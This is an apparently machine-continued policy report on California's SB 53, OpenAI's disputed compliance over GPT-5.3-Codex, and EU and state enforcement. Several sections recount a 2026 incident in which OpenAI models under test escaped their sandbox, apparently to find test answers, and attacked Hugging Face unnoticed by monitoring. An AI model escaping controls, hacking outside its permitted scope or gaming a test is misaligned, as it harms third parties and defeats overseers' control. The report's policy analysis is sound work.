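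The first step depends on which document counted as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. Nolan treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding one, and OpenAI's reply, as she reported it, disputed what that framework meant but not that it applied. OpenAI now relies instead on its Frontier Governance Framework, which it announced only in May, so a court would have to establish what the company relied on in February.

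SB 53 does not explain how to interpret a framework whose wording is unclear. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might read OpenAI's framework the same way. OpenAI could reply that a framework is not a contract, and that the state should not fine a company for breaking a rule whose meaning is uncertain.

The third step is easier to establish because OpenAI itself had described the limits of its monitoring. It could still have argued that its internal use was not "large-scale", but it did not do so in the card. It also had a monitoring system covering all internal Codex use, which suggests that many staff were using these models.

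The fourth step is the weakest, because SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation and the weakness of its monitoring the day of the release, which makes it hard to argue that it was hiding them. But the exception covers only statements, so a company that misreads its framework in good faith can still breach the duty to comply with it.

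### OpenAI's defence and the obvious alternative

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the model had gone through its full testing and governance process, and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. By admitting that the wording was ambiguous, the company made the misreading understandable, but it also conceded that an ordinary reader could find the stricter duty in the text.

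The Midas Project replied that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. SB 53 lets a company revise its framework, so OpenAI could have added the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to the safeguard entry in January and given its reasons. Instead, it put the explanation in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex and left the correction for a future version of the framework.

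Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

### What the Attorney General has done

Under SB 53, the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is responsible for seeking penalties, which according to Nolan could have reached millions of dollars. In February, a representative of his office told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

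Bonta took public action against OpenAI after a different event, in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. He opened a formal investigation of the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) also mentions that the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

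Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). One of his allegations is similar to the Midas Project's. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Its first page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. But California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case.

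Bonta has not publicly said whether the February release broke SB 53, so what OpenAI's framework required is still unsettled.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that the risk behind the disputed passage was real, because models with strong hacking skills got out of OpenAI's research environment and the company did not notice in time. But it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same, since KQED reported that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

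### What became of the passage

In February, OpenAI promised to make the intended meaning of the passage more explicit. In August it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), but it is unclear whether OpenAI has published a corrected version of the passage.

OpenAI has become stricter and now monitors every use of its Astra model as an agent for signs of misalignment, including during training and testing. The monitors can trigger a security response that interrupts the model, which the February system could not do.

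The Frontier Governance Framework is vaguer about misalignment safeguards than the Preparedness Framework, which it replaced for legal purposes. Its second tier for hacking has almost the same definition as the old High threshold but does not require any particular misalignment safeguards. OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" that keep risks at acceptable levels. The new framework also has separate tiers for loss of control, but it describes most of them as "exploratory". OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework but describes it as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires.

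OpenAI may have had good reasons for this. It wrote the new document for two sets of rules, and a general promise is easier to keep accurate as models change. But the Midas Project could build its case only because the old framework linked a named safeguard to a named rating. If OpenAI released a similar model under the new framework, a critic would have to prove that its safeguards were not "appropriate", which is much harder than showing that they were missing.

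The Legislature cut independent audits from SB 53. Auditors might have caught the unclear passage, but the audits were not due to start until 2030, too late for this release.

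## Enforcement and the first year of the rules

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could not sue the company because only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty under the law. In the EU, the European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office and can impose far larger fines.

The hardest test of the Californian law so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems. State officials took the view that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

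### Penalties in California

Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty for any of four failures:

- not publishing or sending a document that the law requires, or producing one that does not comply;
- making a materially false or misleading statement of the kind the law bans;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not following its own safety framework.

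The penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The Attorney General has to win a civil action to collect it, because no agency can issue a fine directly.

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, but smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. A start-up with revenue of $400 million that concealed a fatal incident would therefore break the law without owing a penalty under it. The Attorney General might still be able to use California's unfair competition law.

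SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. A company that published its threshold results 34 days late, as Google would have done with Gemini 2.5 Pro if the law had applied, would owe at most $1 million if the delay counted as one violation, or $34 million if each day counted separately. The lower maximum seems more likely because the statute has no daily rate. A company rushing to beat a rival might accept a $1 million fine for a month's delay.

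OES must review the incident reports that developers file and may review those filed by members of the public. But SB 53 gives it no express power to test a model, demand documents or order a company to do anything. OES can let developers follow a federal rule on incidents instead of California's if it finds that the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chose the federal rule and then broke it would also be violating SB 53.

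Employees are the only private parties who can sue, and only over retaliation. An employee who assesses or manages the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. If the company punishes the employee and the case goes to court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Kodama and Chen add that a general California law protects all employees in the state who report a breach of SB 53, whatever their role.

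These protections matter because insiders may be the only people who know that a company left an embarrassing test score out of its report.

### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets the Commission call on a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

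Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, close to the revenue at which a developer becomes "large" in California. Above that, only the European maximum rises with turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million in the EU. California's Attorney General would have to prove about 300 separate violations to reach a similar sum.

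The fines also support the AI Office's investigations, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. An official who doubts a threshold claim can therefore ask for the test data and, if the answer is inadequate, have someone run the tests again. Bonta could subpoena OpenAI in September, but SB 53 does not entitle him to test a model.

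A signatory that misses one of the code's deadlines does not automatically owe a fine, because fines are for breaching the AI Act and the code is only one way of complying with it. But the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

The AI Act does not require the Commission to announce a request for information, so an inquiry could run for months without the public knowing. This makes the first months of European enforcement hard to judge from outside. Employees can contact the AI Office through an online whistleblower tool. According to Kodama and Chen, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation since August.

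### What is known about the first year

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to implement SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a response to a dilemma. If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may get hurt in the meantime. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence by making companies disclose what they know.

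A year after Newsom signed SB 53, several choices about how to carry it out were still open, including how much detail a safety framework needs and how officials should sort through information about incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The study says the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That description is generous to SB 53, which gives no agency the right to inspect a model or see the data behind a report. Some of the study's writers also have a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group whose principles the law follows, helped write the study and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works for OES.

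So far the public has seen little of the evidence that SB 53 was meant to produce. From 1 January 2027, OES must report annually on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must begin reporting on whistleblowers' disclosures. Both reports will contain only anonymised totals. Until OES publishes its first report, the public will have no official count of the incidents companies reported in 2026.

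The evidence on punctuality is also thin but mildly encouraging. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research in 2025, but it published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of release. One release by one company does not show that every developer now publishes on time.

Timely reports offer little reassurance if developers are weakening the promises behind them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development as they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, because a large developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

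### The Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, to measure their full ability.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing and disclosed what had happened. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of these events triggered SB 53.

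The California Attorney General's Office gives a harsher account in its complaint against OpenAI. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. No court has yet tested these allegations.

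SB 53 does not limit other remedies, so Bonta was free to sue under older laws. His complaint uses them to seek an injunction and "abatement", a court order to end a public nuisance, as well as civil penalties, the only one of the three that SB 53 provides. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), objected that the public should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

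Reports of a wider Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers emerged a day before Bonta announced his subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
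- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

OpenAI lost control of its models, but no account of the attack mentions anyone being hurt. Based on the public evidence, the damage was also far below the $1 billion that would make it catastrophic. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards that sum.

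SB 53's exception for evaluations covers only incidents of deception, and only when they happen during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is narrower than KQED reported when it said the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to find out whether its models would deceive the company. Kodama and Chen also read the exception as covering only tests meant to bring out deceptive behaviour.

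KQED also described the reporting duty as limited to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. This description omits deception, the only type of incident that must be reported for increasing risk even if it causes no harm.

There is a case that OpenAI had to report. Its models got past its controls, its monitoring failed to catch them in time, and a model that can do this and then attack another company seems more likely to cause a catastrophe than anyone had shown before. But the word "deceptive" may not apply, because a model that breaks out through a software flaw has defeated its developer's controls but has not necessarily deceived anybody. OpenAI could also have argued that a test without the usual filters revealed little about the risk from the models it releases.

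According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the state said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that tightened SB 53 in 2025, wrote in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it was "unclear" whether any of the year's incidents did. The state's reading is reasonable, but given the statute's wording, "unclear" seems the fairer description.

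The explanations call for different amendments. If the exception for evaluations had been the obstacle, the Legislature could delete it. But if the attack fell outside the law because nobody was injured and the models' behaviour was not clearly deceptive, deleting the exception would change nothing, and the Legislature would have to widen the definition of an incident.

SB 53 might still apply to the attack in another way. A large developer must describe in its framework how it responds to incidents, secures its unreleased models and manages the risks of internal use. If OpenAI broke a promise it made on any of these, it could owe a penalty even though it had no incident to report.

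### What a report would have added

If the attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell OES, and its report would have been exempt from California's public records law. At most, the public would have seen the attack counted in an anonymised total the following year.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosure therefore told the public much more than a report under SB 53 would have. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg, according to KQED, that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. A mandatory report would have mattered more for a company that preferred to stay quiet. KQED noted that California requires companies to disclose when hackers have stolen their data, but no similar rule requires an AI company to disclose that its model did the hacking. In July, KQED could find only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had disclosed such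 escapes. The others may have had none or may have chosen not to disclose them.

A deadline that runs from discovery also depends on the developer noticing the incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control of its models only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. The complaint treats this as evidence of gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion first and could have reported it to OES as a member of the public, but it did not yet know that OpenAI's models were responsible.

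### The European incident rule

The EU code of practice covers more kinds of incident than SB 53 and sets shorter deadlines for some of them. The European figures below come from Kodama and Chen's summary of the code.

| Event | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not reportable by itself | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Not reportable by itself | 5 days |
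| Death | 15 days if it results from loss of control, access to the weights or a catastrophe | 10 days |
| Serious harm to property | Only as part of a catastrophe costing more than $1 billion | 15 days |
| A model deceives its developer to escape controls | 15 days, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No separate deadline |

The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If so, a signatory such as OpenAI would have had five days to send the AI Office a first report, even if no one had been injured and without having to decide whether its models had been deceptive. It would then have had to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Those reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause, and what the company has done or recommends doing in response. SB 53 requires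 only a date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

The European rule may not have applied to the models OpenAI was testing, because the AI Act generally excludes models still in research and development until they reach the market. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were both involved, so the rule might have covered one but not the other. The Commission could argue that an unreleased version belonged to a model already on the market if both came from the same main training run. Its argument would be weaker if the version came from a new run.

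The Commission also could not impose fines until 2 August, shortly after the attack. The AI Office must keep incident reports confidential, so readers in Europe and California would have depended equally on OpenAI's public account.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin described OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

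The company defined those incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would count, but a model that escaped its test environment and only posted something on a public website, as another OpenAI model did that summer, probably would not. A regulator looking for early warnings would want to know about both, since a harmless escape can reveal the same weakness as a harmful one.

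Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI software company AI Squared, warned that the proposal could create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had already paid for better safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and smaller rivals would now have to do the same. OpenAI made a similar argument against state regulation in 2025, when it told Newsom that early-stage companies often could not absorb the costs of compliance.

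This would matter less if the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, as most of SB 53 does, because a small start-up would then have nothing to pay. Kimura himself thought the proposal could both favour OpenAI and be necessary for safety.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, became more critical of it over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong and that he had worked hard to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. By September, Pho reported, Wiener was saying that leaving out attacks like this one had been a mistake and that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

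Wiener has a point about SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, because it would have required safety protocols and the ability to fully shut down a model, even for unreleased models. But the bill might not have prevented the attack, because a company with a shutdown plan can fail to notice that it needs to use it.

### Newsom's recommendations

Newsom moved closer to his critics on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

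The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The main proposal in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order them to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

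The first two proposals would address problems that SB 53 does not address. A state standard could let readers judge every company's threshold claims by the same measure. Testing at every stage would make it harder for a company to rely on results from an early checkpoint, provided the testers also examined the final version.

Newsom has also signed two laws on outside auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 813 describes these organizations as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model goes beyond the minimum the law requires. Technology trade associations opposed SB 813.

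As the Governor's office describes them, these laws set up and regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one. They could still be useful groundwork, since a register with common standards should help relieve the shortage of auditors that worried Bauer-Kahan's committee in 2025.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

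### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to amend SB 53. The ASSURE Act, or AB 1, would extend incident reporting to escapes like those of the summer and cut the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. If lives were at imminent risk, a developer would have one hour to alert an authority.

The bill would also require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before they use it internally and again before they release it. SB 53 lets each company set the timing of those assessments in its own framework. Requiring two assessments would make it harder for a company to rely on one early test alone, though it would not guarantee that the company tested the exact version it released.

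The largest change is that the state would place evaluators inside large developers. They could see which checkpoint produced a score, how hard the staff tried to bring out the model's abilities, and whether the staff left anything out of the report. That would be much closer to a real check on a threshold claim than a published summary is. Its value would depend on how much the company had to show them and whether the state could find enough good evaluators.

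AB 1 would also redefine a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would cover heavily funded start-ups with little revenue, which SB 53 does not count as large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill would lower the training threshold to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses. Mowshowitz, the blogger who complained about the o1 system card, strongly supports the bill. Bonta, who would enforce it, is a co-sponsor.

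A second bill introduced that day, SB 27, would go further and could limit how much computing power companies devote to AI research. It deals more with the speed of development than with what companies report.

### Other states and Congress

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. Like California's, they are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The study argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

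New York's RAISE Act is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. It has a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and requires more detailed safety frameworks. The added detail could make threshold claims somewhat easier to check, since readers would have more to compare them with. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar, which suggests that New York has not solved the problem of tested versions either.

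Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government a larger role, though none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in force.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make a developer obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer would have to persuade an official that its threshold claim was sound, whereas SB 53 only requires it to publish a summary. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, much as AB 1 would in California. Most of the draft's provisions would not start until 18 months after enactment.
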